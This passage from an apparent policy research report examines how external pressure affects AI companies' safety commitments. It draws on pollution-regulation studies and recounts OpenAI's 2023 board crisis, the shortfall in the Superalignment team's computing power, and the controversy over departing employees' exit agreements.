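Executives may be able to withdraw a veto they have granted, however. Suppose this would cost them $60 million in resignations and bad publicity. They would lose money by withdrawing it to avoid a single $40 million step. But if they expect ten such steps under the conditions in the first row, skipping each one would save $15 million after the expected loss, or $150 million in all, which is more than the cost of withdrawing the veto. Outside pressure therefore matters again over the long run, because it affects whether executives keep the veto.

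*The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes giving an external board the power to delay any release by 90 days, a power the company could not withdraw on its own. The board would have five to seven members, with access guaranteed by contract, and could impose a delay by its own vote or after a petition from employees. The essay draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of England after 1688, when the Crown kept its promises to lenders because Parliament controlled taxation and could credibly threaten to remove the monarch.

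### Five predictions

Outsiders with leverage over a company but few ties to it will get visible, narrow fixes. They know little about its daily work, so, like the donors who asked for elections, they will ask for things they can check from a distance, such as a published policy or a new committee. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, cites research on organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harms. This prediction would be weakened if a company with few outside ties changed how it decides on releases and kept to the change after the attention had moved on.

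Where ties are dense, staff will carry outside pressure into the company. Several studies in the same review found that teams became more willing to invest in responsible AI once customers showed concrete interest, which gave staff an argument that managers with revenue targets could accept. Evaluators can have a similar effect. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, though the developers might have found some of them anyway.

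Staff with outside ties may still keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may withhold information from an outside reviewer because a launch or a higher company valuation benefits them all, or because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. It recommends anonymous reporting, private interviews and a clear explanation of what employees may legally say. These measures all raise p in the inequality.

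Cohesive leaders will resist longer. An executive who controls the votes and has the loyalty of senior staff can refuse a demand without fearing a revolt. In the regime model, cohesion matters mainly where ties are weak, so the strongest resistance should come from companies with a dominant owner and few employees who care what outside researchers think of them. Founders with a majority of votes can also use that control to be cautious, by turning down shareholders who want a faster release.

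Pressures from outsiders who want opposite things will partly cancel out. In the second row of the table, the company takes the step because skipping it would cost an expected $75 million. If a large customer dislikes the safeguard and there is a 15% chance it will cancel a $400 million contract over it, that adds an expected $60 million to the $40 million cost of taking the step. The company then skips the step, even though the outsiders who want caution are pressing as hard as before. The opponent may also be a government. The Conversation's *From oversight to coercion* points to a case in which the US government blacklisted a company for maintaining civil rights protections.

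Alternative backers will weaken external pressure on a company. In the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the most common explanation for public releases was that companies depend on investors and revenue. Participants suggested that labs inside larger technology companies might have more freedom to keep a model in-house. Governments can also be backers. Singh and Reuel say the ways they help include subsidies, priority access to chips and protection from antitrust law. A company's leaders could use the freedom a backer gives them to delay a release for a long time or to launch recklessly.

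### Where the comparison breaks down

Employees can leave much more easily than citizens can. Their departure hurts a company that needs scarce researchers, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it might fail to retain key staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The threat of leaving gives staff some power that few citizens have. But the most worried people are probably the most likely to leave, and afterwards they can't object to the next launch from inside. If they join an evaluator or a government institute, they may strengthen its ties with their former colleagues. Resignations could therefore raise or lower p.

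AI companies also compete with one another, so one that adds a safety step may lose sales to a rival that doesn't. By contrast, a ruler who allowed a free press did not lose customers to a neighbour who censored it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom, and OpenAI's charter raises the same concern. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a reason to follow.

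Outsiders can weaken this effect by pressing all the companies at once. If half of the $40 million cost in the example is sales lost to rivals, a rule that binds every company cuts the cost to $20 million. The company would then take the step even with p at 5% and L at $500 million. Companies may also want such a rule because a rival's carelessness can hurt them. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry.

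Western governments could suspend aid to Kenya but couldn't legislate for it, whereas states have legal authority over companies. A state can fine a company in its territory, require tests, or restrict its supply of chips and electricity, all of which Singh and Reuel mention. Governments have used only part of this power. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concluded from a review of developers' voluntary commitments that no institution could compel a frontier developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. Leverage over an AI company also depends partly on politics, which the company can influence by lobbying legislators or threatening to move elsewhere.

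Finally, the outsiders who press AI companies want different things. The rich Western democracies of the 1990s broadly agreed on what they wanted from other governments, so ties to them could reasonably count as favouring democracy. An AI company has close ties both to customers who are impatient for the next model and to evaluators who want more time to test it. Adding these ties together would show how well connected the company is, but not whether its connections favour caution. To compare companies, a researcher has to record what each outsider wanted.

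## Factories under pollution law

Researchers can count the results for factories, which they can't do for regimes or AI companies. A paper mill must report what it discharges into the river, inspectors record violations, and hundreds of similar sites operate under the same law. Several teams have used these records, along with surveys and interviews, to estimate how outside pressure and a company's own organisation combine.

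Much of this research looks for decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy or office for show while daily practice stays the same. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained it in 1977 as a response to incompatible demands from outsiders, and thought those outsiders often preferred not to look closely. Later work by James Westphal and Edward Zajac put more weight on deception, for instance by a powerful chief executive who would lose personally if the company did what it had announced.

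### Promises under inspection and under threat

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A company that uses this policy is in effect promising to police itself. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies kept such promises. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and used later compliance to judge whether the facilities had followed through.

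Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties, and if inspectors closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it.

Inspections and threats come from the same agency, but a manager can end a threat by signing a promise, while inspections continue afterward to raise the chance that outsiders find out what the facility is doing (p in the previous section's inequality). *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel's earlier study of the same policy, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. So regulators can get promises by threatening facilities, but they get fewer kept promises that way, much as donors got Kenya to hold elections but to do little else.

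The threats may not be why those promises were less reliable, though. Threats were not assigned at random, and facilities that volunteered were probably more committed from the start than those that signed after a warning. Either way, outsiders have more reason to check a promise that a company made under threat.

The finding about facilities with poor records is more discouraging, since those are the ones a regulator most wants to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Frontier safety frameworks also began as promises to self-regulate.

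### Which outsiders a factory hears

Two factories with the same regulators and similar customers often respond to them differently. Delmas and Toffel (2008), in *Organizational Responses to Environmental Demands*, proposed that this depends on which corporate department has the most influence over the factory. Lawyers deal with regulators, campaigners, local residents and journalists, while marketing staff deal with customers and watch competitors. If the lawyers have the most influence, the factory's managers will hear more about regulators and take them more seriously.

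In late 2003 Delmas and Toffel sent a questionnaire to environmental managers at 3,160 American facilities in heavily polluting industries such as chemicals, paper and oil refining. They received 536 replies and could use 493. The managers rated, on five-point scales, how much each corporate department and each outside group had influenced the facility to improve its environmental performance. The researchers measured the pressure itself from public records, such as the environmental voting record of the state's members of Congress and how widely the industries that bought from the facility had adopted ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

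The study also covered two voluntary steps. Customers often ask suppliers for ISO 14001 certification, and 41% of the facilities had it or were working on it. Regulators prefer companies to join government programmes such as Energy Star, and 24% of the facilities had done so.

Each estimate below is the number of standard deviations the second item rises when the first rises by one standard deviation. "Attention" means how much influence managers said a group had on them.

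| Link | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Legal department's influence → attention to regulators, campaigners, residents and media | 0.36 | below 0.001 |
| Measured pressure from regulators and campaigners → attention to them | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Marketing department's influence → attention to customers, suppliers and competitors | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Measured pressure from customers → attention to customers, suppliers and competitors | 0.24 | below 0.001 |
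| Attention to customers, suppliers and competitors → ISO 14001 | 0.40 | below 0.001 |
| Attention to regulators, campaigners, residents and media → government programmes | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Attention to regulators, campaigners, residents and media → ISO 14001 | −0.13 | 0.09 |

In the original units, one more point of influence for the legal department went with 23% more attention to regulators and campaigners. For marketing and customers the figure was 34%. A rise of one standard deviation in attention to customers went with about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale of progress towards ISO 14001. (Delmas and Toffel's text gives two points, but that reads the standardised figure as if it were in the scale's own units.)

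The route through marketing is much better supported. Multiplying the estimates along each chain links a one-standard-deviation increase in marketing's influence to a 0.22 increase on the ISO 14001 scale, and the same increase in lawyers' influence to only a 0.06 increase in participation in government programmes. Lawyers may also discourage some kinds of caution. ISO 14001 requires regular audits, and many American environmental lawyers warned that an audit could uncover violations that regulators would punish. An AI company's lawyers could have the same worry about safety tests that leave a written record.

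The table does not establish that a company's internal organisation matters more than outside pressure, because the two were measured differently. Delmas and Toffel could measure pressure from regulators and campaigners only by state, partly with data from 1989 and 1996, and a crude measure tends to produce a weak estimate. The same manager rated both the department's influence and the facility's attention on one questionnaire, so a manager who gives high scores to everything would create a link between them. A statistical check suggested that this was not a serious problem. Adding an effect in the reverse direction, from attention to the department's influence, did not change the results, but a single survey cannot show which came first.

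The survey also did not settle whether the effects of outside pressure and internal capacity depend on each other. Delmas and Toffel estimated a separate effect for each and added them up. They would have needed a term that multiplies the two to test whether pressure has more effect where the department is strong. They also measured only whether factories adopted programmes. ISO 14001 requires a policy, targets and audits, but it sets no level of pollution beyond a commitment to obey the law, so a certified factory could itself be a case of decoupling.

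### Fourteen pulp mills

In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (2002), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied pollution by comparing 14 mills that made bleached paper pulp with the same technology. They chose the industry for its high emissions and thin profits. Four of the mills were in British Columbia, four in Washington state, three in Georgia and three in Australia and New Zealand. The researchers did not pick the mills at random, because they wanted some with excellent reputations and some without. They conducted about 70 interviews, including with regulators and activists, and collected water pollution figures for most of the mills.

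Pulp mills' pollution had fallen sharply, and the gap between the best and worst mills had narrowed. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) reports that British Columbia's 22 mills cut their organic pollution per tonne of pulp by 91% between 1990 and 1999. Most of the large reductions came from expensive equipment, such as wastewater treatment plants, which companies installed because regulators required it or were about to. Companies could justify the cost because regulators would make their competitors pay it too. By 1999 the mills in the sample generally complied with their permits, discharging on average 37% of the water pollution allowed.

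The style of enforcement seemed to matter less. American regulators wrote more detailed rules and punished violations more often than regulators in the other three countries, and one company with mills on both sides of the border complained of an "enforcement frenzy" in the United States. Yet American mills were as likely to be in the dirtier half of the sample as in the cleaner half. A sample of only 12 mills could have missed a modest difference between countries, but mills within each state or province differed from one another as much as the states and provinces did.

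The remaining gap between mills was wide. In 1998 and 1999, the three mills with the least organic pollution discharged less than a quarter as much as the three with the most. Bigger mills did not pollute noticeably more, and the mills' permits explained only a little of the gap. Kagan and colleagues found that pollution was most strongly linked to what they call environmental management style. They rated each mill on how actively managers looked for environmental problems, how they responded to regulators and neighbours, and how far they had built precautions into routine work such as training and self-audits. They finished the ratings before analysing the pollution data so that the results would not sway them.

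| | True believers | Environmental strategists | Committed compliers | Reluctant compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic pollution (kg of oxygen demand a day) | 1,288 | 2,304 | 3,607 | 4,726 |
| Suspended solids (kg a day) | 4,510 | 3,439 | 6,155 | 7,212 |
| Chemical spills a year (seven US mills) | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The correlation between style and organic pollution was 0.76. It was weaker for other pollutants, and the last column covers little more than one mill. Parent-company profits also explain part of the pattern. Mills with more profitable parents in the early 1990s tended to have more ambitious managers and cleaner water at the end of the decade.

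### What neighbours added

Mill managers talked about a "social licence", meaning they had to keep their neighbours' acceptance as well as their legal permits. "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist," one of them said. Kagan and colleagues couldn't quantify this pressure, so their evidence for it comes from comparing particular mills.

Two of the mills in Washington state were regulated by the same agencies under the same laws. One stood in a large city, in view of office workers and commuters. Its environmental manager met local campaign groups two or three times a month, and the mill invited activists to its permit negotiations. When a pipe burst and foam spread across the bay, the manager called the regulator first and then the campaign groups. The other mill was the main employer in a small town miles from any city, and its managers mentioned no contact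 with campaign groups. After the researchers adjusted for an older, dirtier process it used for some of its production, it still discharged nearly four times as much organic pollution as the city mill. It was not short of money, since its owner's profit margins were above average for the sample.

A study of AI companies would need pairs like these two mills, but this pair doesn't quite separate pressure from management. The researchers classed the city mill's managers as true believers and the small-town mill's as reluctant compliers, so the mills differed in management as well as in pressure. The order of events helps a little, because the city mill had been just as visible under an earlier owner notorious for neglecting the local environment. It became open to activists only after a new owner bought it in the early 1980s, so pressure from the neighbours had not been enough on its own.

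Greenpeace's campaigns against chlorine bleaching in the late 1980s and early 1990s also affected companies very differently. After activists climbed one company's headquarters and hung banners from it, senior executives rethought their approach and hired more environmental staff, so the pressure created internal capacity. A mill in New Zealand instead sought court orders against individual activists and ran its own media campaign. By 1998–99 it had the worst record in the sample for organic pollution and suspended solids.

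One American environmental manager described a link between external pressure and internal capacity, telling Gunningham and colleagues that activists, who could sue the mill or praise it, "give me an incentive to go to my management" and ask for improvements. This matches the regime model's description of how insiders with outside ties behave, and it is probably the closest these studies come to showing such a person at work.

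The evidence from the mills is mixed on whether pressure needs strong staff inside the company. Regulation made even grudging managers install expensive equipment and keep running it, so pressure can produce more than paperwork even where internal commitment is weak. Whether mills went further than the rules required depended much more on their managers. Kagan and colleagues followed three mills with strong environmental management and three with weaker management through the 1990s, using four measures of pollution for each mill, or 12 comparisons in each group. The mills with strong management improved on all 12, in most cases clearly. The others improved on three, none of them clearly.

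Markets limited even the mills that were eager to cut pollution. One Canadian mill spent $1 billion on new facilities and tried to stop using chlorine altogether, but its pulp cost more and the paper came out cream instead of white. The mill lost money and backed away from the plan.

Some companies can't respond to social pressure at all. In *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) studied American trucking, where most companies are small and compete hard on price. Social pressure did little there, because many owners could not afford newer trucks with cleaner engines, and a passer-by who objected to the exhaust was unlikely to know whose truck it was. Frontier developers have far more money than small hauliers, so this result probably applies better to small companies that adapt or resell the developers' models.

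### Faking it and muddling through

A company that adopts a policy and doesn't carry it out may be lying, or it may be badly organised. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, tried to tell these apart in 17 unnamed multinationals. They studied social responsibility policies, which covered matters such as pollution, labour standards and health, and few of the commitments were legally binding. They grouped the companies by industry into twos and threes, each with at least one company that carried out its policy and at least one that didn't fully do so. Then they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and union officials.

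All 17 companies had published ethics codes and social reports, which are easy to publish and don't require anyone to change. To find out whether anything had changed, the researchers asked whether managers' pay depended on social targets and whether the policy affected strategy and daily operations. At one energy company, most employees' salaries were linked to social performance. Asking similar questions about pay and daily decisions would reveal more about a frontier safety framework than reading it would.

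Crilly and colleagues described each company by four conditions:

- whether companies in its industry could easily hide what they did
- whether outsiders agreed on what the company should do
- whether its managers agreed
- whether managers saw the policy mainly as an opportunity or as a way to reduce risk

The researchers used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that reliably accompanied either carrying out the policy or neglecting it.

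Three companies were faking social responsibility. They could easily hide their conduct, and their managers saw the policy as a way to reduce risk and disagreed about what the company owed society. "We have received reputation awards but need to change our internal behavior," said an executive at one of them, a food and drink company. Their social responsibility units were part of communications or corporate relations. At a mining company, the executive in charge of compliance wanted more attention to safety and the environment, but colleagues cared only about the financial bottom line, so "those concerns are out of scope". The executive had the necessary knowledge but lacked authority and a budget.

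Another three companies were muddling through. Outsiders wanted different things from them, their managers disagreed, and head office left local units to interpret the policy. They do not seem to have planned to deceive anyone. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's Chinese factories found that head office knew too little about conditions there. Outsiders could observe conduct fairly well in these companies' industries, so better disclosure alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

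Other companies under similar pressure kept their word. A second food and drink company could have hidden its conduct as easily as the first, but its managers expected to benefit from being trustworthy, for example by recruiting good staff and learning from campaign groups. Elsewhere, managers who agreed with one another carried out the policy even though outsiders disagreed about what they wanted. Conflicting demands therefore seem to do the most damage when a company's own leaders are also divided, which qualifies the prediction that opposing outside pressures partly cancel out.

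The sample had only 17 companies for 16 possible combinations of conditions, so reclassifying one company could change the result. The two routes to decoupling covered only a little over half of the decoupling in the sample. One bank had all the characteristics of a company that would keep its promises but had a mediocre record. It had adopted its policy only in 2004, shortly before the interviews, and its ratings later improved. A researcher who judged a new safety policy after a year could likewise mistake poor early results for a lasting failure to keep promises.

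### Where AI companies differ from factories

Mills report their discharges in kilograms, so two mills with the same process can be compared directly, but AI safety has no such unit. An evaluator can count how often a model helps with a dangerous request in a test, but the count depends on the test and may be a poor guide to the harm the model would do in use. Without an agreed measure of results, a researcher studying AI companies has to judge follow-through from decisions, such as whether a company delayed a launch until a safeguard was ready. This evidence is closer to what Crilly and colleagues collected in interviews than to the mills' pollution figures. Even the mills took work to compare, because the public could not easily obtain the figures and the mills did not all report them over the same periods.

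Pollution rules were also settled by the 1990s. Regulators knew which equipment worked and could write a numerical limit into each mill's permit, which campaigners and investors could then use as a yardstick. AI law has only begun to supply such a yardstick. The new disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union deal mainly with what developers must report and plan for, and each developer writes its own framework under them. The mills' most encouraging result, that reluctant managers cleaned up, may therefore not fully carry over to AI. Those managers acted because somebody could tell them exactly what to install and check that they had done it.

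Familiar harms are also easier to organise against. People near a pulp mill could smell it, and everyone in the city could see foam on the bay. People living near an AI company can't notice a model that it uses only internally. Dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching with chlorine, is a closer comparison, because nobody could see or smell it in the water. In November 1988 it turned up in shellfish near one of the British Columbia mills. By then activists were campaigning against the mill's air pollution and could press provincial politicians. Within six months the company announced a new environmental policy, and the province announced tighter discharge limits and higher fines.

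## OpenAI's board crisis and the end of its Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered to the board of a charity, most of whose directors held no shares in the business. Altman presented this as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg that June, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). The directors dismissed him in November and agreed to take him back five days later.

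### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investment. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap negotiated in advance, with any excess going to the non-profit. OpenAI told investors that the non-profit would keep control, and that only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. According to the legal analysis *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, investors and employees signed a partnership agreement accepting these terms.

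OpenAI's directors had the legal authority, but Microsoft supplied the computing power and had pledged up to $13 billion, though it owned only a minority of one subsidiary and had no seat on the board. Employees also held stakes in the business, which was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion. In November 2023 they were about to receive a large payment by selling some of those stakes to outside investors.

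### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, four of the six directors signed a document dismissing Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sutskever later testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but waited until Altman's friends no longer formed a majority of the board.

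The board announced the decision on Friday, writing that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but its statement gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chairman and quit. At a staff meeting that afternoon, an employee asked whether they would ever find out what Altman had done, and Sutskever answered "No." According to *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI*, the executives then pressed the directors for about 40 minutes on a video call, but the directors refused to give examples, citing legal reasons.

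Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return with him while looking for a way to run OpenAI without him. Sutskever testified that they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger, but the other directors were more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

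The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), confirmed only that a majority had signed and could not check that every name belonged to an employee. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal.

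On Tuesday the directors gave in. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Fortune (2023) reported that people considered both more investor-friendly than the directors they replaced.

### What the directors objected to

Toner testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She had also complained that Altman did not tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

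Two of the complaints concerned safety checks. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the company's safety board to review a new model. She had asked the department's head and received a different account, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

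Much of the directors' evidence came from Murati. Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo for them, largely from screenshots she gave him. He testified that he had not spoken to the other people named in it, saying "it didn't occur to me".

Altman testified in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and attributed the disputes to "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. However, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reported that, during the talks about his return, he had offered to apologise publicly for a misrepresentation. Taylor and Summers later defended him over ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released as a research project, by pointing out that the model behind it had already been available for more than eight months.

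The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concern about product safety, security or the pace of development.

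Toner agreed in a Wall Street Journal interview, summarised in The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, that the directors acted over trust and not AI safety. Trust still matters for safety, because directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's account of a safety review cannot tell whether the review worked. But OpenAI's directors were not trying to stop a launch or obtain a particular test, so the crisis is better evidence of who could overrule Altman than of how OpenAI would have handled a warning about a dangerous model.

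The review was also less independent than a court's would have been. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. According to Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, the review produced no written report, so outsiders have only the company's summary.

### Why legal authority was not enough

The board lost, though no court ruled against it, because it could not run OpenAI without Altman's supporters, and outsiders gave those supporters somewhere else to work.

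Microsoft had the most leverage because it could supply or withhold computing power and hire the whole staff. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", which she found "terrifying". Investors explored legal action to force the board to reverse itself. Customers started asking OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Cohere about switching, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who applied. Some of these outsiders wanted Altman back and others only wanted his staff, but they all made it harder for the directors to hold out, and no outsider with similar leverage took the directors' side.

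Employees had several reasons to sign the letter. If OpenAI collapsed, the shares they were about to sell could become worthless. Microsoft's offer let them threaten to quit without much risk of unemployment. Many trusted Altman, and few probably knew the directors well. The letter can't show how much each reason mattered, because nearly everyone signed it and some may have done so because their colleagues had. After Altman returned, OpenAI gave employees an extra month to sign up for the share sale.

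In the regime model, ties abroad help restrain a ruler. But OpenAI's staff had ties to investors and prospective employers who wanted Altman in charge, and those ties protected him from the board. He had leadership control even while he had no job at the company.

The directors could still threaten to let OpenAI collapse. When executives told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. She later said she was responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer. But a collapse would not have stopped the work, because hundreds of researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, with no non-profit board overseeing them. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, told Guest and Meaker: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

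### Would a better explanation have saved the decision?

A rival explanation is that the directors' silence was to blame. In their letter, employees complained that the board had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process that people could trust. WilmerHale's lawyers found that the directors had rushed, had not warned important stakeholders, and had not given Altman a chance to answer. Sutskever thought they rushed because they were inexperienced. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* also raises the issue of legitimacy, arguing that four people made a decision that affected everyone and explained it only in the vaguest terms.

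The board's silence also let others explain Altman's dismissal. One popular story was that believers in AI catastrophe had staged a coup. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi calls this a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies.

The directors had reasons for keeping quiet. Toner says they expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop them if he found out in advance. Sutskever, who feared leaks, sent his memo as a disappearing email. After the announcement, publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati, the new interim chief executive, who did not tell her staff that her own complaints had influenced the decision. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports Toner's testimony that Murati told the directors she would serve only if they could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself, but said she was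 waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realize that she could determine the outcome.

Murati's conduct is the best evidence for the competing explanation. If she had told staff on Friday what Altman had said to her about the safety review, some senior researchers would probably have hesitated, and her name would not have headed Monday's letter. But she had the opportunity and chose not to, and a better press release from the board would not have changed that. Microsoft's offer and the share sale would also have remained.

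My own reading of the evidence would be hard to prove either way, so it is safer to put the point conditionally.

If the directors had explained their decision and Murati had backed them, they might have kept enough of the staff to bargain with Microsoft. If she had still changed sides, a full explanation would probably have given them only a few more days. Their legal power depended on employees accepting its use, and explaining a decision is one of the few ways to win that acceptance.

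### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Sutskever led it with another researcher, Jan Leike. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to that share. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

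The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and the bulk in the final year. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, less than half of the 5% a year in the second reading. That share would fit a promise to provide most of the compute in the final year, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months.

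Unlike the polluters Short and Toffel studied, OpenAI had no inspectors checking whether it kept its promise, and outsiders could not see how it divided its chips. The public learned of the shortfall only when insiders described it.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its share. A sixth source disagreed, saying the problems had existed from the start. If so, the crisis weakened a team that was already failing to get its share.

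Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. At least six more safety researchers had left in the preceding months. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and promised "rigorous testing", with more emphasis on models under development than on theories about future ones. That is a defensible research strategy. The remaining staff kept their expertise, but they lost a budget commitment that they could publicly hold the company to and a leader senior enough to press for it.

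### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company and to keep the clause secret. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

In May 2024 Vox revealed these terms. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known of the provision. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and promised to correct the paperwork. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban applied to both sides.

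This is the clearest case in this episode of outside attention increasing safety capacity, but it also needed an insider. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, had refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose his shares. His case let journalists describe a specific clause that readers could easily understand and former employees could check in their own contracts. In the same month, the press also exposed OpenAI's failure to give Superalignment a fifth of its chips. OpenAI fixed only the clause, which cost it little to remove, whereas providing the chips would have been very expensive.

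### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them, because those laws mainly cover illegal conduct and governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them.

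They asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- a culture in which staff may discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against those who go public after other channels have failed

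OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. After the WilmerHale review, it had also created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, but this falls short of the second principle, under which complaints would also go to people outside the company. Outside recipients matter most when the complaint is about the company's own leaders.

Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company had dropped its threat to former employees' shares less than two weeks before, but current employees could still lose their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about their contact with an outside evaluator.

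## State attorneys general and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

After Altman's return in November 2023, a non-profit still controlled OpenAI, and the company's investors wanted that to change. In late 2024 they invested another $6.6 billion. The money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company, with shares, no cap on profits and possibly board seats for investors, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). To convert safely, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object.

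### Why charity law gave two states a say

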